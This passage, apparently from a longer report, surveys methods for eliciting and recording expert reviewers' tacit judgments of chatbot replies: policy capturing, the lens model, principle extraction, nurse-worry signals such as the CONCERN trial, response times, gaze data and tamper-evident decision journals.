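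One dataset suggests that professionals may also misjudge how complicated their reasoning is. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile contained 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and the psychologists rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They believed that the answer lay in patterns among the scores, so a weighted sum of the scores should work poorly. Yet such a sum predicted the typical psychologist's ratings with a correlation of 0.77.

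This doesn't prove that the psychologists were adding up scores in their heads. Goldberg notes that such models predict judgments well but are less suited to explaining how people combine cues. A weighted sum can closely match the judgments of someone who reasons quite differently, so fitted weights are better evidence of what a reviewer will do next than of how the reviewer reasons.

### The lens model

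Policy capturing shows which features go with a person's verdicts, but not whether the person is right to use them. To study that, researchers run a second regression that predicts the actual outcome from the same features. The comparison is called the lens model, after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that people see the thing they are judging only through a set of imperfect cues. Its equation is

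r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

In the fever example, the outcome could be how dangerous a panel of paediatricians later finds each reply:

| Term | What it measures | In the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between judgments and outcomes | How closely the clinician's ratings follow the panel's |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | Whether the clinician gives the features suitable weights |
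| Re | How well the features predict the outcome | How much of the danger the three features capture |
| Rs | How well the features predict the judgments | How closely the clinician sticks to one formula |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether the clinician tends to be right when departing from the formula |

Suppose that G is 0.9, Re and Rs are both 0.8, and C is 0.1. The clinician's accuracy is then

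0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.576 + 0.036 ≈ 0.61

The developer could also replace the clinician with the regression fitted to the clinician's own ratings. The regression applies the same weights every time, so its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.72. It would be more accurate than the clinician, because fatigue and distraction can make the clinician's ratings inconsistent.

The clinician matches the formula only if C reaches 0.4, since 0.576 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.72. C measures valid knowledge that the formula misses. For example, the clinician might rate one reply as more dangerous than the formula predicts because it cites a hospital leaflet that doesn't exist. Such departures raise C if the panel agrees with them, but not if they only reflect the clinician's bad mood.

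A low Rs is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that the clinician is inconsistent, or that they consistently use something nobody recorded. Having them rate some of the replies again would help distinguish the two.

### When a model beats the person it copies

Goldberg compared each psychologist with a model of that psychologist, using the diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had given the patients:

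| Who or what judged the profiles | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The models beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they copied, though usually by a small margin. Goldberg had built and tested them on the same patients, but that doesn't fully explain their advantage. When he built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model still beat the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

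The average rating of all 29 psychologists, however, was more accurate than the model of it. Averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency, so the model had little left to improve and lost some valid knowledge. A developer who can afford several clinicians per reply may therefore do better to average their ratings than to model them.

Later findings are mostly consistent with Goldberg's. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task environments in 78 papers (the 2008 journal version covers 249 environments). People's judgments correlated 0.55 with outcomes on average, compared with 0.64 for models of those people. C averaged only 0.05.

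The advantage seems to be much smaller for experts. In tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the lens equation gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Group | G | Re | Rs | C | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

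Experts were not more accurate here, but they worked on less predictable tasks. Their knowledge beyond the listed features nearly made up for their inconsistency.

C was also higher when people had to find the cues for themselves (0.13) than when the researchers supplied them as numbers (0.03). A clinician reading a chatbot's reply has to find the cues, so a model of the clinician will probably gain less than these averages suggest.

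The averages have weaknesses too. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a model's accuracy needs testing on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have distorted their conclusions about when models help.

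Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people improve when shown their own fitted weights or only the outcomes. People applied better weights more consistently when they learned how the features related to the outcome. This suggests that a clinician would benefit more from seeing which features the panel's findings depended on than from seeing the weights fitted to their own verdicts.

A model can also predict better than a person without having captured anything special about that person's judgment. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes predictions of how faculty would later rate students. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, while an equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes (1972) argues in *Slitting the Decision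 Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even models with random weights are superior to human judges.

Outperforming the clinician therefore does not prove that a model contains the clinician's criteria. Predicting that clinician's new verdicts better than a model of a colleague does would be stronger evidence.

### Extracting written principles from preferences

In policy capturing, somebody has to choose the features. Newer methods have a language model suggest them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from pairs of replies with a record of which one people preferred, and looks for a short list of written principles (a "constitution") that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices:

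1. A language model studies the pairs and suggests principles that might explain the choices.
2. A second model groups suggestions that mean roughly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. It tests how well each remaining principle accounts for the choices.
5. It keeps the principles that pass.

The measure of success is the percentage of the original choices that an AI judge reproduces when it follows the principles. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the people were. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would have the same repeat rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If their lapses were random, even a perfect list of principles could match only about 80% of their choices.

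Other methods use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one text. HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues, 2025), as Spangher and colleagues describe it, keeps the features that best predict people's verdicts, then uses a language model to describe what the texts with each feature have in common. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reward models used in training. One of its features was active for texts about privacy, respect and responsible communication, and was associated with human preference.

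These methods can summarize thousands of verdicts as a page of principles that people can read and dispute. But a principle that predicts a verdict may not be the reason for it. If longer replies tend to be more accurate, "prefer the longer reply" could predict verdicts well even if no reviewer cared about length.

### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher and colleagues measured how much written criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. For ratings, they used 317 million judgments that people had already made in ordinary life, such as accepting a code change, giving a paper a prize or upvoting a joke.

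For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the judgments:

- **Programs** check things that a computer can test exactly. For a code change, one program checks whether tests that used to fail now pass.
- **Written criteria** are descriptions that an AI judge applies, such as whether the author explains what changed and why. Spangher and colleagues combined the scores on these criteria with the programs.
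- **A full model** learns directly from the texts and the judgments, and can use anything in the text, whether or not anybody has named it.

They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the preference that they could put into words is

(AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

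For upvotes on Reddit stories, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. Some of the results were as follows:

| Judgment | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share put into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on Reddit stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes accepted on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
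| Upvotes on Reddit jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |

The share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Humour was near the top of the lower range, which surprised the researchers. The share for an individual task can be well below the share for its field, as it is for accepted code changes.

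The share describes only what a model could predict. The full model for accepted code changes reached just 0.692, so all three methods missed most of what decides whether a change is accepted. Some of it, such as the project's priorities that week, isn't in the text.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

A gap between the written criteria and the full model could mean that the researchers stopped looking for criteria too early. To estimate how many they had missed, they borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and fishes again. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the more fish the lake is likely to hold.

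Spangher and colleagues had language models propose criteria in several rounds, and counted how many proposals in the last round were new. They then estimated the most that the undiscovered criteria could add:

possible further gain = gain so far × (share new / (1 − share new))

For the Reddit stories, the search raised the AUC by 0.015, and 36.7% of the last round's proposals were new. The possible further gain is about 0.009 (0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633). The gap was 0.127, so more searching of this kind would not close it.

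The estimate assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. The search kept producing new proposals, but they added less and less. The researchers tested the formula by stopping each search early and checking whether the later gain stayed within the estimate. The paper's main text reports that it did in all 30 tests, but the appendix reports that it did in only 18 of the 30. Most of the failures came from very early stops, and from the third round on the estimate held in 13 of 16 tests. On four tasks, including predicting which press releases journalists picked up, undiscovered criteria could close the gap completely.

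Language models proposed the criteria or took them from rubrics and guidelines found online, and no specialist wrote any for the study. Interviews like those with the neonatal nurses might add criteria that neither source contains.

### More judges, wider gaps

The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in each decision (rank correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). Experts' selections were the easiest to put into words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. In fiction, written criteria predicted experts' lists of the best stories as well as the full model did.

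Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the criteria behind a crowd's votes may be hard to put into words simply because the votes mix several standards.

Some of their own results support the second explanation. They looked at which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit communities for readers and writers. The written criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 with one set of weights for all four communities, and between 0.696 and 0.837 with separate weights for each. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was disagreement about which criteria mattered most. This can't be the whole explanation, because splitting the data by subfield did not close the gap in eight other tasks. A developer should still fit each reviewer or group separately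 before concluding that their judgment is tacit.

Familiarity with other work in the field may also matter. For citations, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based model information about how often similar papers had been cited, without adding any criteria. This closed 46% of the gap, perhaps because recognizing that a paper is new requires knowing earlier work. The same information did not narrow the gap for jokes.

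### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

The gap that Spangher and colleagues measured is a difference between models. They tried to rule out causes other than tacit knowledge one at a time, but they say explicitly that they have not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge as people hold it.

The full model may have learned something unrelated to quality. For example, a story posted at a busy hour gets more upvotes, and details in its text may reveal when it was posted. The researchers searched for such features and corrected for them. On the Reddit stories, this lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards 0.73, which would leave about half of the gap. For the acceptance of research papers, the correction brought the full model below the written criteria, so the researchers don't attribute that gap to tacit criteria.

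They also tested whether the AI judge was too weak to apply the criteria properly. They estimated that an ideal judge would raise the AUC by at most 0.031, and combining the scores in other ways made no difference. But when two people read texts that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria, they could often name what was good about them, such as a clearly made point, a twist at the end or a new idea. They found these qualities hard to describe in more detail, and AI judges had trouble detecting them. For some texts, naming a quality may be easier than explaining it well enough for a machine to recognise it.

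A wide gap also doesn't mean that the missing part is good judgment. In the lens model, C counts only departures from the formula that turn out to be right. Spangher and colleagues compared their models with people's choices, not with a later outcome, so the gap may include fashions and prejudices that voters share. A full model trained on clinicians who are too easily reassured by a warm tone would reproduce that error.

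### What gets lost when written criteria decide

The gap affects which texts rank first. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had actually chosen, such as several answers to one question, and compared the two models' top-ranked texts. When the models predicted that different papers would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

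They then had language models write many answers to the same prompts, as developers do in training, and compared the full model's top choice with the top choice by the written criteria. The full model's choice ranked, on average, around the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the written criteria's choice ranked only around the 60th percentile by the full model. Choosing by the full model therefore still mostly meets the written criteria, but choosing by the written criteria alone loses more of what the full model captures.

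One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. The written criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. It got top marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue, which was strong on voice but weak on rising tension and payoff.

No human judged these generated texts, and the difference between 60 and 70 is modest. The researchers also did not train a language model on either set of preferences to see whether its writing got worse. The result is consistent with Farrow and colleagues' finding that rubrics often missed planted medical errors, but it is weaker evidence.

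None of the 42 tasks involved paid reviewers of AI outputs, and most had far more data than one clinician could supply. A full model may be useless when there are few verdicts. On one task with 1,568 very short stories, the model that learned from the texts alone reached an AUC of 0.559, while the written criteria reached 0.605.

A developer with many thousands of verdicts could still use both kinds of model. Where the full model predicts "unsafe" and the written criteria predict "safe", a clinician may be able to say what the criteria lack, though not always. Spangher and colleagues tried to name what was missing by studying such texts, examining the full model's internal features and asking the two human readers, but no attempt closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

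## Recording behaviour instead of words

A concern that reviewers can't put into words may still affect what they do. Before marking the fever reply unsafe, the clinician may have paused, scrolled back to "isn't really herself" and opened the parent's earlier messages. Software can log all of this without asking for an explanation, and it can also offer a one-click "concerned" button that requires no reason. Such records avoid the risk that asking for reasons will change the verdict, but someone then has to work out what a pause or a click means.

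### Nurses' worry in hospital records

The best evidence that behaviour can reveal unease comes from hospital nurses. Like the neonatal nurses whom Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed, they often notice trouble early, for instance from a slight change in a patient's colour or alertness. The CONCERN early warning system estimates nurses' worry from records they already keep, as Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often than the hospital requires, so the system looks at the following:

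- how often nurses recorded heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and whether they did so at unusual times
- how often they added comments to these measurements
- whether they gave extra medicines as needed or withheld scheduled ones
- which topics came up in their notes, such as chest pain or general concern
- the time of day, the date and how long the patient had been in hospital

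For measurements, CONCERN counts the entries and ignores their values, which can reveal problems that the values don't show. For example, a patient's oxygen level may look normal only because the nurse keeps turning up the supply, and nurses often add a comment to alert the doctor. However, CONCERN does take 21 of its features from the content of notes.

The developers trained the system on past hospital stays to predict which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. It displays a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and updates it every hour. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues report a lead of 42 hours over two standard scores based mainly on vital signs, meaning that a red icon predicted events 48 hours away about as well as a high value on the standard scores predicted events 6 hours away. Staff did not necessarily get 42 hours of extra warning for each patient.

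### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether showing staff the icon helped patients. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 units, in four US hospitals, to display the icon for a year, while the other 37 continued with usual care. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays:

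| Outcome | Icon displayed (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |

The preprint describes the stays as 11.2% shorter, but its ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%. The 95% interval for the reduction in deaths is 22% to 47%. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

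The rise in transfers was unexpected, because the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed reducing them as an aim. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues argue that staff moved patients to intensive care sooner, while treatment could still help. Their explanation is plausible given the fall in deaths, but they offered it after seeing the results.

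The rise in transfers also makes the death count harder to interpret. The count included only deaths that were the patient's first serious event, so it left out anyone who died after an unplanned transfer. Extra transfers could therefore have made the icon look more effective than it was. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because if both groups had been the same size, the units with the icon would have had about 58 more transfers but 133 fewer deaths.

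The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' worry. No unit displayed a similar icon based on vital signs alone, so any reasonable prompt to look at a patient again might have helped. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results. All the hospitals were in the north-eastern United States, the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some patients moved between the two kinds of unit.

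### Asking nurses for a number

A simpler method is to ask nurses how worried they are. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses in four hospital units score each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. Nurses didn't have to explain their scores, which makes this the closest hospital equivalent of a "concerned" button.

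On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed a transfer to intensive care. The figure was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4, the highest. Most patients who scored 4 were not transferred within a day, but some may have avoided a transfer because the nurse called for help.

Three reviewers who did not know the scores also examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration. In 380 of them (77%), at least two reviewers agreed with the nurse. The rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for more experienced nurses, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition improves with practice and feedback. Because the reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, the 77% does not show how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

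Agreement between nurses is harder to judge. When two nurses scored the same patient, they agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave about 98% of patients a 0 or 1 at the start of a shift, and two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about 96% of the time. The patients whom two nurses scored may have been sicker than average, so the agreement expected by chance could be lower than 96%.

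A nurse's worry can also help cause the event it predicts, because a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then decide on a transfer. A developer would face the same problem if they tested a "concerned" button against the final verdict of the clinician who pressed it. Testing it against the verdict of a panel that did not know about the click would be fairer.

A bare score also leaves out what the nurse was worried about, just as a stated probability does. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that many warning systems include nurse worry, although its meaning isn't always clear. According to *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on such tools, a Dutch scale adds some detail by listing nine indicators, including breathing, agitation and the nurse's subjective observations. A "concerned" button could similarly offer a few optional boxes,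 including "can't say why".

### Why close choices take longer

Response time is even easier to record, because the reviewer doesn't have to press anything extra. Psychologists often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, which can be pictured as a marker that starts halfway between two lines, one for reply A and one for reply B. As the reviewer thinks, the marker drifts steadily towards the better reply's line, while random impressions push it back and forth. When it reaches a line, the reviewer chooses that reply. This happens quickly if one reply is much better. If the replies are about equally good, it takes longer and the choice could go either way.

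Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average decision time = a × tanh(ad) / d

Here d is how much better the reviewer finds A, and a is the distance from the starting point to each line. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If d is 0, the average time is a². With a = 1, the formulas give these results:

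| How much better A is (d) | Chance of choosing A | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 48% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 25% |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the response time halves. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is when the choices are nearly always the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and finds that they add little when preferences are weak.

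A slow choice can also come from a cautious reviewer. Suppose d is 0.5 and the reviewer waits for more evidence, so that a is 2 instead of 1. The preference is the same, but the average decision takes more than three times as long, and the chance of choosing the better reply rises from 73% to 88%. The formulas also leave out the time needed to read the replies, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this time may depend on the text.

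### Response times in preference learning

Response times could help when reviewers disagree. Suppose two people slightly prefer reply A and a third strongly prefers B. A majority vote picks A, although the average preference may favour B. If the first two hesitated and the third answered at once, that would be a hint that the third reviewer's preference was stronger.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal a group's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. Choices alone cannot do this. The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and are all equally cautious.

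The method was tested on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With response times, the method scored about 0.998 on similarity to the group's average preference, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard method that used only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and it may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot replies, which take much longer to read than two sums of money.

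Results from simulated response times are more impressive but less informative. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that treats a person's faster choices as stronger preferences. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard method. But the researchers generated those times by assuming that strong preferences produce fast choices, so the result doesn't show whether this is true of real reviewers, which a developer would need to know.

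The same researchers also tested real response times from 227 crowd workers who compared AI replies. They compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times and adjusted for text length, but the times still weren't a useful signal. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

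Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their preferences. A developer could avoid this problem by stopping the timer when the reviewer gives a verdict, before asking for anything else.

### Where radiologists look

An eye tracker can record which parts of an image or text a reviewer looks at, and for how long. *GazeGNN* (2023) describes a model that classifies chest X-rays using both the image and a record of where radiologists looked. Removing the gaze data lowered every measure of performance, but accuracy stayed above 80% and the average AUC above 0.900. The gaze data also shifted the model's attention to abnormal areas it had previously missed.

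The benefit of recording eye movements may be very small. In *Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification* (2022), a chest X-ray model had an average AUC of 0.865 with a map of eye movements and 0.856 without one. The model with the map ranged from 0.831 to 0.898 across five rounds of testing, so a difference of 0.009 means little. *Follow My Eye* (2022), which used the gaze of two radiologists to train a model for knee X-rays, warns that gaze may vary greatly between experts.

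Neither gaze tracking nor a highlighted excerpt can mark the question that the chatbot failed to ask in the fever reply. The tracker might show that the clinician looked back three times at "isn't really herself", which would give an engineer a useful place to start. It would not show whether the clinician was worried about the child or trying to work out what the parent meant.

### Applying this to AI review

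Extra measurements take effort, and a nurse with other patients has little reason to make them unless something seems wrong. The closest equivalents in AI review are probably optional checks, such as opening earlier messages, looking up a dose or asking for more information. A long pause is weaker evidence of concern, because it may come from a difficult sentence, tiredness or a phone call.

A developer can remove some of these other causes by comparing reviewers with themselves. Suppose a clinician's past reviews show that

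expected time = 10 seconds + 0.25 seconds × number of words

A clinician should take 40 seconds to read a 120-word conversation. If the clinician spends 95 seconds on it, scrolls back twice and marks it "safe", the developer could ask a second clinician to review the conversation. The extra 55 seconds is a reason to check the verdict, but not to change it.

Very short approval times are easier to interpret than longer ones. If a programmer approves a long, unfamiliar command after half a second, they almost certainly didn't read it. An approval after 20 seconds doesn't show that they read it, since they may have been looking at something else.

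The biggest obstacle is again that most review verdicts are never compared with an outcome. CONCERN's developers could learn which habits mattered from records of 217,166 hospital stays, which included deaths, transfers and other events. A developer without such records might discover that clinicians reread some replies more than others, but not whether those replies were worse. Planted errors and second panels could help, but they would supply far fewer cases.

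### Reviewers who know they are being measured

People may change their habits once a system starts to measure them. In an interview for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the nurse researcher Kelly Gleason points out that charting practices vary even within a unit and that busy nurses may enter measurements late. Gleason also suggests that CONCERN may encourage nurses to show their worry through charting. This could help patients, but a model trained on the old charting habits might then make less accurate predictions.

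Reviewers of AI outputs may have stronger reasons to adapt. If an employer treats fast verdicts as careless, reviewers can leave the page open while doing something else. If it treats slow verdicts as inefficient, they may stop rereading replies that worry them. Either policy would make the times less informative, and the second would also make the reviews worse.

Reviewers may also reasonably object to being monitored. CONCERN uses records that nurses already had to keep for patient care, but tracking a reviewer's eyes or every mouse movement creates a new record of the worker. An employer could use that record to set pay or decide whom to dismiss, and crowd workers may not be able to afford to refuse. A developer could reduce these risks by telling reviewers what it logs, keeping the logs from their managers and deleting the raw data after a fixed period.

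A "concerned" button is less intrusive than recording timing or gaze, because reviewers decide when to use it. A developer could try the button first, then add timing or gaze data only if a trial with volunteers shows that the data helps find planted errors that reviewers don't flag with the button.

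## Decision journals and blind repeat reviews

A click on a "concerned" button records that a reply worried a clinician that day, but not what the clinician knew at the time or whether the same reply would worry them a month later. A decision journal can record what they knew, because people write down a judgment and their reasons for it before they learn how things turned out. To check whether the clinician would judge the same reply the same way again, a developer can put old replies back into the queue without telling them.

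### What to write down

The template in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping a Decision Journal* begins with the date, the decision and the variables that bear on it. A reviewer of AI outputs can keep an entry shorter than that. The clinician might have written this about the fever reply:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written | 3 March, 10:42 |
| What I saw | The parent's message and the chatbot's reply. No earlier messages, no other reviewer's verdict |
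| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Confidence | 80% that at least two of three paediatricians will find a serious error |
| Cue | "Isn't really herself" right after "drinking less" |
| What would change my verdict | The child is playing and drinking normally, or the reply says to call a doctor today |
| Check on | 31 March, when the panel reports |

The second line matters because the parent may have described the child's drinking in an earlier message that the review page didn't show. If so, the clinician made a sound judgment on incomplete information, and the developer should repair the page. The line on what would change the verdict gives an engineer two edits to test. On 31 March, the developer can calculate a Brier score from the 80% estimate.

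A reviewer who grades hundreds of replies a day doesn't have time to write an entry like this for every verdict, since each takes a minute or two. If reviewers choose which verdicts to write up, they will probably choose the memorable ones, so the software should randomly select most of the verdicts that get written up.

### Hindsight bias

Suppose the two-year-old turns out to have been badly dehydrated. The clinician may remember being almost certain that the reply was unsafe, and a colleague who passed it may remember having doubts. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. *Hindsight Bias*, by Blank, Musch and Pohl, credits a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff with starting the field.

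The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a well-known experiment from that year. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups were each told a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A fifth group was not told the outcome. All of the students then said what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand. Students gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told, although at least three of the four groups had been told something false.

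The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it describes as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. If the 0.39 is in standard deviations, as is usual, the two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations.

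Reviewers seldom learn the outcome, so hindsight bias is most likely to matter after an accident, when an investigator who already knows that a child was harmed asks whether the reviewer should have noticed. A journal entry written before the accident at least shows what the reviewer had seen and how sure they were.

### Showing that nobody edited the entry

An investigator also has to trust that nobody rewrote the entry after the accident. A date from the developer's own server is weak evidence, since whoever controls the server can change both the file and the date. A cryptographic hash makes such changes detectable. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns an entry of any length into 64 characters. The same entry always gives the same string, but changing "80%" to "90%" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way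 to write a second entry with the same hash. The developer can use it like this:

1. When the clinician saves the entry, the software calculates its hash.
2. The software sends the hash, but not the entry, to an outside time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both digitally.
3. An auditor later recalculates the hash from the stored entry and compares it with the signed one.

If the two hashes match, the entry existed in this form at the signed time. The service never receives the medical conversation. However, if an entry is only the word "unsafe", an outsider could work it out by hashing a few likely words and comparing the results, so the software should add random characters to each entry before hashing it.

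A reviewer could still write one entry that says "safe" and another that says "unsafe", then delete whichever turns out wrong. To make this detectable, the software can include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Changing or removing an old entry then breaks the chain, and an auditor can detect the break as long as an outside party holds the latest hash. Hashes can't show whether the reviewer was honest or wrote the entry before talking to a colleague.

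### Whether journals improve judgment

There is almost no direct evidence that decision journals work. Kahneman recommended them because people remember their own decisions as better than they were, but there seem to be no controlled trials comparing people who keep a journal with people who don't.

The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested a procedure called deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that would be expected but are absent, and does the same for alternative diagnoses. Looking for absent findings would suit the fever reply, whose main fault is a missing question.

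Combined results are mildly positive. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) found that guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) looked only at tools that doctors could use at work. It found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations after excluding three studies in which people had first trained with the tool. An effect of that size means the average person using a tool does better than about 58% of those without one.

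Reflection seems most useful when a first impression is likely to mislead. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) reports an experiment in which 36 trainee doctors evaluated diagnoses for six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. When the trainees went back to these four and reflected on them, average scores rose from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4 among second-year trainees and from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-years. No group took a second look without the reflection procedure, so some of the gain may come from having another try.

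Other trials found no improvement in accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four difficult cases. Students who wrote down their first impression were right 47% of the time. The final diagnoses of students asked to consider two alternatives were right 42% of the time, and those of students asked to consider six were right 41% of the time. These differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 70 diagnoses that students changed after reflecting, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW on cases designed to mislead doctors. It made no difference to accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*.

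In the trial by Lambe and colleagues, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the reflecting students' forms in about 70% of cases, even though many of them finally chose something else. This result is more encouraging for record keeping because a second reader could have seen the correct diagnosis on those forms, although listing more guesses also gives more chances to be right.

In these procedures, doctors reflect before settling on a diagnosis, whereas a reviewer who writes a journal entry after the software has locked the verdict can't use it to improve that verdict. Any benefit would have to come later, from comparing old entries with outcomes. The main argument for journals in AI review is therefore that they make judgments auditable.

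### Noise audits

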